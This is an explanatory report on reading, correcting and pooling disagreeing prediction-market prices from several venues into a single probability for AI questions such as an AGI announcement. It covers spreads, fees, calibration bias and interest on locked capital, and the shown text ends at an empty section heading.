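# Combining Disagreeing Prediction-Market Prices into One Probability for an AI Question

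## What the venues publish and why their numbers differ

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. People commonly read a contract's price as the probability of the event, so if a contract pays $1 and costs 13 cents, they take the chance to be about 13%. Several exchanges often list the same event, and their prices often differ. In June 2026, one exchange quoted about 5% and another about 13% on the chance that OpenAI would announce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as capable as a person, before 2027. An analyst who needed one number for a risk assessment could take the plain average, 9%, but would then be assuming that both prices measure the same thing equally well.

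In 1988, a prediction market on the University of Iowa's computer network predicted the vote shares in the US presidential election better than opinion polls did (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, *Makers and Takers*, 2026). US regulation then held prediction markets back for decades. By 2026, the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket handled billions of dollars a month, mostly on sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections, according to an analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026). AI makes up a small share of this trade, with dozens of contracts and about $25 million in volume. This report uses "venue" to mean any site that publishes a crowd's probability, including sites that are not exchanges.

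### Contracts and order books

A YES contract pays $1 if the event happens, a NO contract pays $1 if it doesn't, and the losing contract pays nothing. One of each always pays exactly $1 in total, so the two prices should add up to about $1. Gebele and Matthes (2026) start from this condition when they compare ten venues in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*.

The price can be read as a probability because of how traders expect to profit. Someone who believes the chance is 30% expects a YES contract to return 30¢ on average, so they expect to profit from buying below 30¢ and selling above it. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, so the price settles where the two balance.

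The price that balances the two sides need not equal the traders' average belief. The economist Charles Manski showed this in 2006 with a model that Bürgi and colleagues summarise. Suppose that traders have equal funds, are indifferent to risk, and stake everything on the side they prefer. Each pair of contracts sold at a price p takes p dollars from a YES buyer and 1 − p from a NO buyer, so a fraction p of the traders must be on the YES side, believing the chance is above p, while the rest believe it is below. If the YES buyers all sit just above p and the NO buyers think the event impossible, the average belief is p × p, or p². If the YES buyers are certain and the NO buyers sit just below p, it is p + (1 − p)p, or 2p − p². At a price of 30¢, the average belief could therefore be between 9% and 51%. Other economists found that price and average belief coincide if traders size their positions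 to maximise the logarithm of their wealth and their beliefs spread symmetrically, but this result fails for the other standard utility functions of the same family. Theory alone gives weak support for treating 30¢ as 30%, and most of the support comes from how often events at each price have happened.

An exchange also rarely has a single price. Its order book lists every standing offer to buy or sell. The highest price a buyer offers is the bid, the lowest a seller asks is the ask, the gap between them is the spread, and their average is the midpoint. In the example in Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, the bid for YES is 71¢ and the ask is 74¢. An offer to buy YES at 71¢ is equivalent to an offer to sell NO at 29¢, so the ask for NO is 29¢ and, by the same logic, the bid is 26¢. Someone who bought both contracts would pay 74¢ + 29¢ = $1.03, and the extra 3¢ is the spread. An exchange creates new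 contracts when a YES buyer's price and a NO buyer's price add up to a dollar. On Polymarket, for example, a 60¢ bid for YES matches a 40¢ bid for NO, and the dollar becomes one contract for each buyer.

### What each venue's headline number is

Kalshi received its licence from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, in November 2020. It trades in dollars and has no cap on stakes. When Bürgi and colleagues examined its site in May 2025, the percentage beside each outcome was the price of the last YES trade. One of their examples is a contract on US inflation exceeding 0.3% in April 2025. Six days before the figure came out, YES cost 32¢ and NO cost 72¢, so the YES bid was 28¢ and the midpoint was 30¢. Kalshi displayed 28% because the last trade was at the bid.

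Polymarket runs on a blockchain and settles in a digital token pegged to the dollar. Its headline price is the midpoint between the best bid and ask, or the last trade if the spread is wider than 10¢. This rule would have given 30% for the inflation contract. The same orders can therefore produce headline prices two points apart, depending on the display rule.

PredictIt is an older US exchange that limits how much each trader may stake. It operated under a no-action letter (a regulator's promise not to prosecute), which the CFTC withdrew in August 2022.

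Manifold is a play-money market. Its users bet a currency called mana, which, according to Manifold's FAQ, they cannot turn into cash, though they can donate it to charity at 100 mana to the dollar. Any user can create a question, and the creator decides how it resolves. The headline number is the current price. An automated market maker, which is a formula that trades with anyone, sets this price and moves it after each trade. Users can also post their own orders, and CryptoSlate's *Manifold Predictions Review* explains that a new trade fills against those orders before it reaches the formula.

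A common formula of this kind keeps the number of YES shares multiplied by the number of NO shares constant. Suppose the pool holds 50 of each, which makes the price of YES 50%. A trader pays 10 mana, which adds 10 shares of each kind, and takes out YES shares until the product is back at 2,500. That leaves 60 NO and 41.7 YES. The price of YES is the number of NO shares divided by the total, 60/101.7, or 59%. The pool is so small that a modest bet raised the displayed probability by nine points.

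Metaculus is a forecasting platform where people state probabilities directly and stake no money, so its forecasts need no correction for interest on locked-up capital. According to Metaculus, its headline number, the Community Prediction, is a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. In the site's example, forecasts of 80%, 60% and 20% produce a Community Prediction of 60%, while their simple mean is 53%. Users compete for points, and they maximize their expected score by entering the probability they believe. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who believes 80% can expect 28 points for entering 80% but only 21 for entering 90%. How these incentives affect accuracy, compared with money, is an empirical question.

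### Arbitrage and its limits

When two exchanges disagree, a trader can profit from the gap without any opinion about the event. Suppose YES costs 40¢ on one exchange, while on another YES costs 46¢ and NO costs 54¢. Buying YES on the first and NO on the second costs 94¢. One of the two will pay $1, so the trader gains 6¢ whatever happens. This trade, called arbitrage, tends to close the gap because the purchases push the lower YES price up and the higher one down.

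Fees are the first deduction from the profit. Until April 2025 Kalshi charged anyone who accepted a standing offer $0.07 × P × (1 − P) per contract, where P is the price in dollars. On the 54¢ contract that comes to 1.7¢, which leaves a gain of 4.3¢ on an outlay of 95.7¢, or about 4.5%. That is an excellent return if the contract settles next week, but if it settles in a year, a savings account might pay close to the same amount with less risk. Gebele and Matthes show that, in general, an underpriced bundle yields a sure profit only when it costs less than 1 − Δ, where Δ is the combined cost of trading on both venues. Smaller gaps can therefore last indefinitely even if no trader is making a mistake.

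Locked capital is a problem specific to trading across venues. On Polymarket, a trader who holds a YES and a NO contract on the same event can hand both back and receive $1 at once. Neither Kalshi nor Polymarket accepts the other's contracts for this, so an arbitrageur who has bought one on each must fund both positions in full and wait for settlement. This difference matters because many traders are looking for mispriced contracts. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) estimates that traders extracted about $40 million from inconsistent prices within Polymarket alone between April 2024 and April 2025. It also notes that one half of a trade may go through while the other fails, leaving the trader with an ordinary bet. That risk is at least as great between exchanges.

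The trader also needs an account and money at both venues, in dollars at one and in tokens at the other, and local law may bar them from either. The trade is impossible with Manifold or Metaculus, because a position in mana cannot offset one in dollars and Metaculus forecasts cannot be bought or sold.

Contracts that look alike sometimes settle by different rules. Kalshi settles its question about the highest temperature in New York City using a weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket has used one at LaGuardia Airport. A trader who bought YES on one and NO on the other could lose both bets on a day when the stations' readings differed. AI questions leave more room for such differences. According to the rules reproduced in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, Kalshi's AGI contract pays if OpenAI itself announces AGI, which is a different event from outside experts agreeing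 that AGI exists.

Gebele and Matthes matched over 100,000 events from 2018 to 2025 and found that about 6% were live on more than one venue at the same time. Prices for contracts they judged equivalent differed by 2–4% on average after trading costs, even where trading was heavy. The eight-point gap between the AGI quotes of June 2026 is well outside that range, though the gap on the same question was smaller in late 2025, when the news site The Information put Kalshi and Polymarket at 11% to 15%.

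Gebele and Matthes conclude that such gaps come from obstacles to trading and do not reflect disagreement about the event. The role of obstacles is well supported, but the absence of disagreement is harder to establish from prices, because obstacles explain why a gap stays open, not what opened it. Two crowds with different information, separated by fees and lockup, would produce the same pattern as two crowds with the same beliefs and some noise. The difference matters greatly to an analyst because noise around a shared belief calls for averaging, while separate pieces of information may justify an estimate more extreme than either quote.

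### Log odds, calibration and the Brier score

Comparing and combining quotes requires a scale on which a gap of a given size means the same thing everywhere, and percentages are a poor one near 0 and 100. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3. The log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. They are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it, with no floor or ceiling. Going from 45% to 55% is a step of 0.40 in log odds. Going from 1% to 11% is also a ten-point rise, but it is a step of 2.50 in log odds, because the odds go from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 8. The scale also treats YES and NO alike. Kalshi, in its guide to reading prices, calls a move from 20¢ to 30¢ a much larger shift in risk than one from 70¢ to 80¢. In log odds the two moves are equal, at 0.54 each, because when YES rises from 70¢ to 80¢, NO falls from 30¢ to 20¢.

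A venue is calibrated if events happen as often as its prices imply. For example, if it priced 200 contracts at 70¢, about 140 should pay out. If only 120 do, the price overstated the probability by 10 percentage points. Bürgi and colleagues ran this check on 46,282 Kalshi contracts that closed by April 2025. Prices tracked outcomes fairly well overall, but buyers of contracts under 10¢ lost more than 60% of their money. Ignoring fees, a loss of that size on 5¢ contracts means that about 2 in 100 pay out, rather than the 5 the price implies. This matters for AI questions because many of them trade at low prices.

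A venue's probabilities can be perfectly calibrated but not very informative. If 30 of 100 events happen, a source that gives every event a 30% chance is calibrated. So is a source that gives 60% for 40 of the events, of which 24 happen, and 10% for the other 60, of which 6 happen, but the second source is more useful. The Brier score measures this difference. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The first source scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. The second scores 0.24 on its 60% group and 0.09 on its 10% group, which averages to 0.15 across all 100 events. Answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25. According to Metaculus, its Community Prediction scored 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021. Some sets of questions are much easier than others, so this score does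 not show that Metaculus is better than a venue that scored 0.15 on other questions.

### The order of work

Combining several quotes into one estimate has a natural order, because early errors carry into every later step. The analyst first reads a usable price from each venue, which may well differ from the headline price, and corrects it for known distortions such as interest on locked capital. Only then can the analyst sensibly choose a formula for pooling the probabilities and decide how much weight each venue deserves. Finally, the analyst decides whether to publish the result, since the separate quotes are more informative than their average if the contracts turn out to describe different events.

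## Turning a quoted price into a comparable probability

Venues compute their headline numbers differently, so an analyst comparing them has to use the order book instead, where there is one, and read every book by the same rule.

### Last trade, midpoint or average

The last trade is the easiest number to find, but it is noisy. Each trade happens at the bid or the ask, so the last price can jump across the spread even when nobody has changed their mind. In an example from Polymarket, the bid is 34¢ and the ask is 40¢. The last trade implies 34% after someone sells at the bid and 40% after someone buys at the ask, while the midpoint stays at 37%.

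The midpoint also has a weakness, because it depends on the best offer on each side, however small. In the Kalshi inflation contract with a bid of 28¢ and an ask of 32¢, Bürgi and colleagues found only $33.60 worth of YES contracts for sale at 32¢, with another $3,336 worth at 33¢. Buying the contracts at 32¢ would have moved the midpoint from 30% to 30.5%. That change is small, but in a market with fewer offers, the next offer might be ten cents away. An analyst can guard against this by choosing a sum, say $500, and taking the midpoint between the average prices at which someone could buy and sell that much.

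Averaging the midpoint over a time window also reduces the effect of single orders, but the average is slow to reflect news. If a contract sits at 10% for twenty hours and news then lifts it to 20% for four, the 24-hour average is 11.7%, which poorly reflects what traders now think. The current midpoint is therefore better when a contract has just moved on news, while averaging suits a quiet contract.

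Some venues quote odds instead of prices, and the midpoint then depends on whether the bid and ask are converted to probabilities before or after averaging. Election Betting Odds' *FAQ* describes how its site averages prices from several exchanges, including Betfair, where a quote of 50 means a 1 in 50 chance. A bid of 50 and an ask of 25 convert to 2% and 4%, with a midpoint of 3%. Averaging the quotes first gives 37.5, which converts to 2.7%.

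### Thin books

Suppose a contract on an obscure AI lab has one bid at 1¢ and one ask at 99¢. The midpoint is 50%, although nobody has offered to trade near that price. Election Betting Odds uses the same two prices to explain its rule for wide spreads. If the spread is more than 10 points, the site uses the bid alone, on the grounds that the bid is a solid lower bound, so the lab gets 1%. If the bid is also above 50%, the site uses the ask instead.

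This rule works well for elections with many candidates, where a contract that nobody trades usually belongs to someone with no chance, but less well for a single yes-or-no question. The NO side of the same book also has a bid of 1¢ and an ask of 99¢, so the rule gives YES and NO 1% each, and the two probabilities add up to 2% instead of 100%. A similar shortfall arises whenever a wide spread straddles 50%. The rule can also make the estimate jump. A bid of 5¢ and an ask of 15¢ give 10%, but if the ask rises to 16¢, the estimate drops to 5%. Election Betting Odds reports an average spread of about a point or less, so it rarely needs the rule.

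Polymarket's practice of falling back on the last trade keeps YES and NO adding up to 100%, but the displayed price can still jump when the spread passes 10¢, and the last trade in a book like this may be very old. The book shows only that the probability is somewhere between 1% and 99%. That range is uninformative, so an analyst should leave such a venue out of the estimate.

### Stale quotes and unequal times

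Many contracts trade rarely. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined 210,608 Kalshi contracts up to the end of 2025 and found that the median contract had 47 trades in total. A contract with 47 trades over six months would trade about once every four days. The order book is often fresher than the last trade, because traders can revise their offers without trading. But offers also go stale, because a bid posted before a piece of news stays in the book until its owner cancels it or another trader accepts it.

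Quotes read at different times can differ even when the venues agree. If an analyst reads one exchange at noon and another at four, an OpenAI announcement at two may account for the whole gap between the quotes. An analyst can avoid this by choosing one cutoff and taking the latest quote before it from every venue. Bürgi and colleagues built their price histories this way. If a contract's final trade came at 5:57 pm, they took the last trade before 5:57 pm on each earlier day.

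Historical data can make it hard to match prices from the same moment. Le inferred the times of Polymarket trades from blockchain records, with an error of about three hours, and so excluded the last three hours before settlement when comparing Polymarket with Kalshi. With an error that large, nobody can tell which exchange reacted first to an afternoon's news.

### Markets with several outcomes

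When a market lists several outcomes of which exactly one will happen, the probabilities should add up to 100%, but the prices often don't. Bürgi and colleagues report that on Kalshi, buying the cheapest available YES contract on every outcome costs more than $1 in total. Using midpoints removes the part of the excess that comes from the spread, but the analyst still has to scale the midpoints so that they add up to 100%.

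Suppose five labs are competing for the top place in a ranking, and their contracts have midpoints of 60%, 25%, 12%, 8% and 5%, which add up to 110%. Dividing each by 1.10 gives 54.5%, 22.7%, 10.9%, 7.3% and 4.5%. Another method raises every price to the same power, chosen so that the results add up to 100%. Here the power is about 1.085, and the results are 57.4%, 22.2%, 10.0%, 6.5% and 3.9%. Division cuts every price by the same proportion, while the power method cuts low prices proportionally more. The power method fits the evidence better, because traders overprice cheap contracts the most.

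Scaling is wrong if more than one of the outcomes can come true. Contracts on AGI by the end of 2026, 2027 and 2028 are a common case, since an announcement in 2026 would make all three pay. Their prices should rise with the date, and the difference between one year's price and the next is the probability for the later year. If a contract with an earlier date costs more than one with a later date, at least one of the quotes is stale or mistaken.

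### From a point to a band

Because of the spread and fees, even a fresh quote is compatible with a range of probabilities, from the bid minus the fee to the ask plus the fee. A trader who accepts standing offers gains from buying YES only if the probability is above this range, and from buying NO only if it is below, so traders whose estimates fall inside the range have no reason to accept either offer.

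Polymarket and Kalshi both charge the trader who accepts an offer a fee of rate × p × (1 − p) per contract. Polymarket's rate for technology contracts is 0.05, compared with 0.07 for Kalshi in the data Le studied. The table shows a worked example with invented quotes for one AI question.

| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Bid and ask | 8¢ and 11¢ | 11¢ and 14¢ |
| Midpoint | 9.5% | 12.5% |
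| Fee for buying NO at the bid | 0.07 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.5¢ | 0.05 × 0.11 × 0.89 = 0.5¢ |
| Fee for buying YES at the ask | 0.07 × 0.11 × 0.89 = 0.7¢ | 0.05 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.6¢ |
| Band | 7.5% to 11.7% | 10.5% to 14.6% |

The midpoints differ by three points, but the bands overlap between 10.5% and 11.7%, so both quotes are compatible with a probability of 11%. The overlap also rules out arbitrage. Buying YES on Kalshi costs 11.7¢ with the fee and buying NO on Polymarket costs 89.5¢, for a total of $1.012 to receive a guaranteed $1. The bands separate only when the two purchases together cost less than $1, and spread and fees can't explain a gap that large.

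The band changes with the fee schedule, so an analyst should record the schedule's date with the quote. Polymarket charged 0.04 for technology contracts until 20 November 2026. The contract's category matters more than the date. Polymarket charges only 0.01 for non-election political contracts, so a question about an AI law could carry a fifth of the fee on a question about an AI model. Kalshi rounds the total fee up to the next cent, which makes small orders expensive. Someone who buys a single contract at 11¢ pays a 1¢ fee instead of 0.7¢.

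Traders who post an offer and wait pay lower fees and may get a better price, but they risk never trading. Polymarket charges them nothing. The cryptocurrency exchange Gemini, which also runs a prediction market, charges them a rate of 0.0175, compared with 0.07 for traders who accept offers. The band in the table excludes this strategy and the cost of having money locked up until settlement, which would widen the band on long-dated contracts.

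### What a price implies about beliefs

A band describes the beliefs at which someone would trade against the quotes, but it doesn't determine the crowd's average belief. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2006) derived limits of p² and 2p − p² on traders' average belief when the price is p. The range is widest at 50¢, where the average belief could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. It is 0.25% to 9.75% at 5¢ and 1.7% to 24.3% at 13¢. In this model, the AGI quotes of 5% and 13% from June 2026 could therefore come from two crowds with the same average belief, anywhere between 1.7% and 9.75%.

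Besides indifference to risk and all-or-nothing stakes, Manski assumes that traders are too small to move the price and that their budgets are unrelated to their beliefs. If budgets and beliefs are related, the price gives a share of the money instead of a share of the traders. At a price of 13¢, traders who think the event is more than 13% likely hold 13% of the money. The result also holds if traders learn from the price, provided that nobody's belief moves from one side of the price to the other.

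Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied with a model in which traders choose how much to stake. Each trader maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which penalises large losses heavily. At price p, a trader with wealth y and belief q buys y(q − p)/(p(1 − p)) contracts, where a negative number means buying NO. The stake grows with wealth and with the gap between belief and price. The market clears when these positions sum to zero, which happens when p equals the wealth-weighted average belief.

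For example, suppose two traders with $1,000 each believe 10% and 20%, and a third with $8,000 believes 5%. The price is (100 + 200 + 400)/10,000, or 7%, while the simple average of the three beliefs is 11.7%. The two would be equal if wealth were unrelated to belief. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that weighting by wealth may improve the forecast, since people who judge well should grow richer over time. That argument requires traders with a long record of bets, which few people can have on AI questions. The model also assumes that traders cannot move the price and that nobody trades to hedge. A worker who buys YES on AGI as insurance against losing a job would break the second assumption and may pay more than the contract is worth as a bet.

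If traders' attitudes to risk differ from logarithmic utility, the price is usually still close to their average belief. In Wolfers and Zitzewitz's simulations, the gap is typically less than a percentage point when beliefs span ten points. Traders who are less cautious than logarithmic utility implies pull the price towards 50%, and more cautious traders push it away from 50%.

They also compared prices with directly reported beliefs, using 1.4 million forecasts from a free contest on American football games. Prices on a betting exchange stayed close to the contestants' average belief, and where they differed, the prices were further from 50%. Cautious traders would produce this pattern, which conflicts with Manski's assumption that traders are indifferent to risk. His limits are a worst case in any case, because reaching them requires a crowd split into two extreme camps.

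The football evidence is less reassuring for AI questions. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that prices are less dependable near $0 or $1, when beliefs are widely dispersed, or when something restricts trading. A contract on AGI within a year or two may well meet all three conditions. Beliefs about AGI probably vary far more than beliefs about a football game, where everyone has seen the same teams play.

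### Measured biases

A price that equals traders' average belief can still be wrong, because that belief can be wrong. Prices can be checked against outcomes without knowing what traders believe. Researchers most often find a favourite–longshot bias, in which cheap contracts pay out less often than their prices imply and expensive ones pay out more often.

Bürgi and colleagues found heavy losses on Kalshi contracts under 10¢. They kept contracts with at least $1,000 of trading and a final spread of no more than 20¢, and collected daily prices for up to ten days before closing. They regressed each YES contract's profit on its price. In the July 2025 version of the paper, the fitted profit in cents is −1.736 + 0.034 × price. A 5¢ contract loses 1.6¢ on average, which implies a chance of 3.4%, and a 95¢ contract gains 1.5¢, which implies 96.5%. The fitted profit is zero at about 51¢.

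The bias appeared at every interval from the closing day to ten days earlier, in both heavily and lightly traded contracts. It may be shrinking, since the coefficient on price fell from 0.048 in 2024 to 0.021 in 2025. An analyst who applied the 2024 figure to a 2026 price could overcorrect.

Le's study is broader, with 353 million trades on 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts. Le sorted the Kalshi trades into 216 groups, by six subject areas, nine intervals before closing and four trade sizes, and fitted a line in each group between the log odds of the price and the log odds of the event. A slope of 1 means prices are spread out correctly. A slope above 1 means they are too close to 50%, which is the favourite–longshot bias, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. The slopes in the table combine all trade sizes. Le did not compare the last three subject areas across exchanges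 because Polymarket had too few such contracts.

| Subject | Kalshi, 1–2 days before closing | Kalshi, 1 week to 1 month | Kalshi, over 1 month | Polymarket, over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 1.08 |
| Sports | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 1.34 |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 1.07 |
| Finance | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.20 | – |
| Weather | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 | – |
| Entertainment | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.96 | – |

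When Le grouped Kalshi prices into 10-point ranges, political prices differed from the actual frequencies by 11.7 points on average, compared with 0.7 to 2.2 points in the other areas. Polymarket's political prices were also too close to 50% on average. But for contracts with more than a month to run, as most AI contracts have, Polymarket's slope was only 1.08, compared with 1.73 on Kalshi.

Trade size mattered only in Kalshi's political markets, where the slope was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100, so the large trades happened at prices further from the truth. A time-window average that weights trades by size would inherit this distortion. Sports markets showed no such effect, and the effect on Polymarket disappeared once Le accounted for trades on the same contract sharing an outcome.

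Trades on the same event share an outcome, so a thousand trades on one election are closer to one observation than to a thousand. This limits how much we can learn from 353 million trades. When Le grouped trades by event, the standard errors grew about fiftyfold, and roughly half of the variation in slopes between groups was noise.

Le's finding that most areas are well calibrated seems to conflict with the bias that Bürgi and colleagues found across Kalshi's categories. The results may differ partly because the studies looked at different prices. About two-thirds of the prices in Bürgi and colleagues' data were 10¢ or less or 90¢ or more, while Le left out every trade below 5¢ or above 95¢. An AI contract at 3¢ is in the range that Le excluded, where Bürgi and colleagues found heavy losses.

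### Recalibration and its limits

Le's fitted lines double as a correction formula. If P is the price and p* the corrected probability, then

logit(p*) = a + b · logit(P),

where logit means log odds, b is the slope and a is an intercept that shifts every probability up or down. In Le's example, a political contract trades at 70¢ a week before closing. With a slope of 1.83 and an intercept of zero, the corrected probability is 83%.

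The correction is more dramatic for a low price. For a contract at 13¢, the log odds are ln(0.13/0.87) = −1.90. Multiplying by 1.73, Kalshi's slope for political contracts with more than a month to run, gives −3.29, and converting back to a probability gives 1/(1 + e^3.29), or 3.6%. Political intercepts average close to zero, but their typical size is 0.21 in either direction, which would move the answer to 2.9% or 4.4%.

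Le's data contain no separate AI category, so an analyst with an AI question has to choose which platform and category to take a slope from, and that choice largely determines the answer. Polymarket's long-dated political slope turns 13% into about 11%, while Kalshi's long-dated entertainment slope turns it into about 14%. On Polymarket, technology launches fall into a residual group that holds 42.5% of the contracts, and Le did not compare that group with Kalshi.

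Le also tested borrowing almost directly, by predicting one subject area's slopes from those of the others. The predictions were poor. Even within politics, slopes at different times before closing ranged from 1.53 to 2.87 for Electoral College contracts and from 0.54 to 1.64 for Trump administration contracts.

Le suggests that the areas differ because strong opposing convictions may keep political prices near 50%, while weather traders overreact to forecasts of the next day's conditions. AI questions could plausibly show either pattern, because people hold firm opposing views about AGI and a surprising model release could set off an overreaction. Le's data cannot confirm either explanation, so they offer little help in deciding which pattern to expect in AI questions.

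There are only dozens of AI contracts, too few to fit a and b reliably on those contracts alone. Many of them also depend on the same few companies and the same trend in capabilities, so their outcomes are likely to be correlated. If AI progress were faster than expected for a year, many YES contracts would pay out at once, and the fitted intercept would mostly reflect that one surprise.

For now, it is more defensible to keep a = 0 and b = 1 for the main estimate and show how far a few borrowed slopes would move it. A slope from contracts with more than a month to run already includes any distortion from locked-up capital, so an analyst who applied it and then corrected for interest would partly correct for the same distortion twice.

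## Correcting long-dated prices for interest and lockup

Traders can be certain of an outcome and still have no reason to push a contract's price closer to $1, because buying it locks up money that could earn interest elsewhere. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) uses this to explain the price of a 2025 Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. NO traded at about 96¢ for months, which implies a 4% chance of his return if read as a probability. A trader who spent $1,000 on NO at that price would collect about $1,042 at settlement, a gain of 4.2% over most of a year. Short-term government debt paid about as much.

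### Prices as discounted probabilities

Gebele and Matthes write the price of a contract as

P = E[X] · D(τ).

E[X] is the expected payout, which equals the probability for a contract that pays $1 or nothing. τ is the time until the winner can collect, and D is the discount factor, the value to a trader today of a guaranteed dollar paid at that time. At 4% a year, D is 0.962 for a dollar paid in one year and 0.889 for a dollar paid in three. Besides interest, D includes any compensation a trader may want for having the money locked up or for the risk that the platform fails. τ runs until the payout, which can come some time after the event. On Polymarket, anyone may propose an outcome and others then have two hours to dispute it, but a dispute can take much longer.

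A price of 96¢ isn't enough to determine D, because the missing 4¢ could reflect delay, doubt about the outcome, or both. To separate the two, Gebele and Matthes looked for contracts with almost no doubt left. From all 323,342 markets that Polymarket had listed by the end of 2025, they kept reasonably active ones that were open for at least two weeks and had one side at 90¢ or more for seven straight days. They dropped markets where the price later reversed sharply. For each length of time to settlement, they then took the highest prices, which should reflect the least doubt. If the highest price 180 days before settlement is 98¢, for example, the implied rate is 4.2% a year.

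The estimated interest rate depends on how close to the highest prices Gebele and Matthes drew their curve. A curve through the highest prices implies an average rate of 3.06% a year. Curves drawn slightly lower, at the 0.1 and 0.5 percentiles of the implied rates, give 4.36% and 6.89%. Any remaining doubt about the outcomes makes these rates too high. Gebele and Matthes checked some of the contracts by hand and found questions where doubt should be tiny, such as whether the Earth is flat and whether US inflation would exceed 8.1% in 2025.

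They then tested whether the discount explains why distant contracts look underpriced. Using 154,298 daily prices of 90¢ or more from 4,273 markets, they regressed the gap between outcome and price on days to settlement. The slope was 0.000168 per day, so contracts a year from settlement were underpriced by about 6 percentage points more than contracts about to settle. Dividing each price by D reduced the slope by 48%, 60% or 88%, depending on the curve. The reductions were slightly larger when the curve came from events other than those it corrected.

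This is good evidence that delay lowers the prices of near-certain contracts, but I would treat the 88% figure with some caution. It comes from the highest of the three rates, which is the most likely to include doubt about the outcome as well as interest. The sample was also selected with hindsight, because it leaves out markets that reversed. A 92¢ contract has more time to collapse over a year than over a week, so this selection probably removes more failures at long horizons. That would make distant contracts look more underpriced than they were.

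The correction improves accuracy modestly. For prices more than 180 days from settlement, it reduced the average squared gap between prices and actual frequencies by 20%, compared with 1% for prices within 30 days of settlement. The square root of that average, which measures the typical gap, fell from 7.0 to 6.3 percentage points for the distant prices. Their Brier score fell only from 0.1070 to 0.1063, because most of a Brier score comes from the uncertainty of the events, which adjusting for interest cannot remove.

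### Why dividing by D fails for a YES–NO pair

Dividing every long-dated price by D, as the equation suggests, can give probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Suppose a contract settles in three years, YES costs 45¢, NO costs 55¢, and D is 0.889. Dividing gives 50.6% for YES and 61.9% for NO, which add up to 112.5%.

One YES and one NO together pay exactly $1 in three years, which is worth 88.9¢ today. But the pair costs $1 today, because its buyers must put up a full dollar to create it and, on Polymarket, can redeem it for $1 at any time. The buyers therefore overpay by 11.1¢ between them, and the equation for a single contract cannot show how they split that loss.

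In the Jesus market, the YES buyers bore the whole cost of the delay. NO buyers paid 96¢ for a certain dollar, which was a fair price given the wait, while YES buyers paid 4¢ for a contract worth nothing. Dividing the NO price by 0.96 gives 100%, the sensible answer, but dividing the YES price by 0.96 raises it from 4% to 4.2%, which is the wrong direction. Division works for the near-certain side of a contract, which is the side Gebele and Matthes used in their slope test. For a contract near 45¢, neither side is near-certain, so the analyst needs another approach.

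### The band of beliefs that keeps traders out

Take a trader who believes the chance is q and would hold any contract until settlement. YES costs P and is worth qD today, so buying it is profitable only if q is above P/D. NO costs 1 − P and is worth (1 − q)D, so buying it is profitable only if q is below 1 − (1 − P)/D. A trader with a belief between these limits does better by leaving the money elsewhere:

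1 − (1 − P)/D < q < P/D.

At a price of 45¢, three years from settlement and with 4% a year available elsewhere, the band runs from 38.1% to 50.6%. The price could stay at 45¢ whether every trader believed the probability was 40% or every trader believed it was 50%, because in neither case would they expect a trade that moved the price toward their belief to earn more than the 4% a year.

The band is 1/D − 1 wide at every price, but the price is rarely in the middle of it. At 45¢, slightly more of the band lies below the price than above it, and at 5¢, nearly all of it lies below. The table shows the band for several prices. The last column applies when the venue pays interest and the trader gives up only 0.5% a year.

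| Price of YES | 4% a year, one year | 4% a year, three years | 0.5% a year, three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5¢ | 1.2% to 5.2% | 0% to 5.6% | 3.6% to 5.1% |
| 20¢ | 16.8% to 20.8% | 10.0% to 22.5% | 18.8% to 20.3% |
| 45¢ | 42.8% to 46.8% | 38.1% to 50.6% | 44.2% to 45.7% |
| 80¢ | 79.2% to 83.2% | 77.5% to 90.0% | 79.7% to 81.2% |

For the 5¢ contract with three years to run, the formula gives a lower limit below zero. Even someone certain that the event will not happen would earn more at 4% a year than by buying NO at 95¢. This is true of any YES price below 1 − D, here 11.1¢, so a low quote on a distant event is compatible with a probability of zero. The same problem affects prices near $1. *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate*, a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, gives the example of someone who knows that electric vehicles will have more than 20% of the market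 in 2030. Buying a contract at 89¢ would return $1 by then, while putting the same 89¢ in five-year government bonds at 4% would return more than $1.08.

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, derived the same band, using β for 1/D, and called it a no-trade region. They added a delay to Manski's model to work out its effect on the price. At 80¢, most of the band lies above the price, so the delay deters more potential YES buyers than NO buyers and the price falls. At 20¢, it deters more NO buyers and the price rises. Delay therefore pulls prices towards 50%, at least when the distribution of traders' beliefs is symmetric with a single peak. Page and Clemen also simulated markets of 10,000 traders and found the same pull when the traders were risk-averse.

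Antweiler (2012), in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, had already modelled traders who give up the return on other investments when they buy a contract. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, restates the model's demand equation, and solving it for the beliefs at which demand is zero gives exactly the limits above. Antweiler's traders dislike risk, so the band does not depend on Manski's assumption that traders are indifferent to risk. In this model, the lost return also affects the two sides unequally. Someone who pays 18¢ for a YES contract worth 20¢ earns 11%, while someone who pays 78¢ for a NO contract worth 80¢ earns 2.6%. If both could earn 8% elsewhere over the same period, only the YES buyer would trade.

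### What the band leaves out

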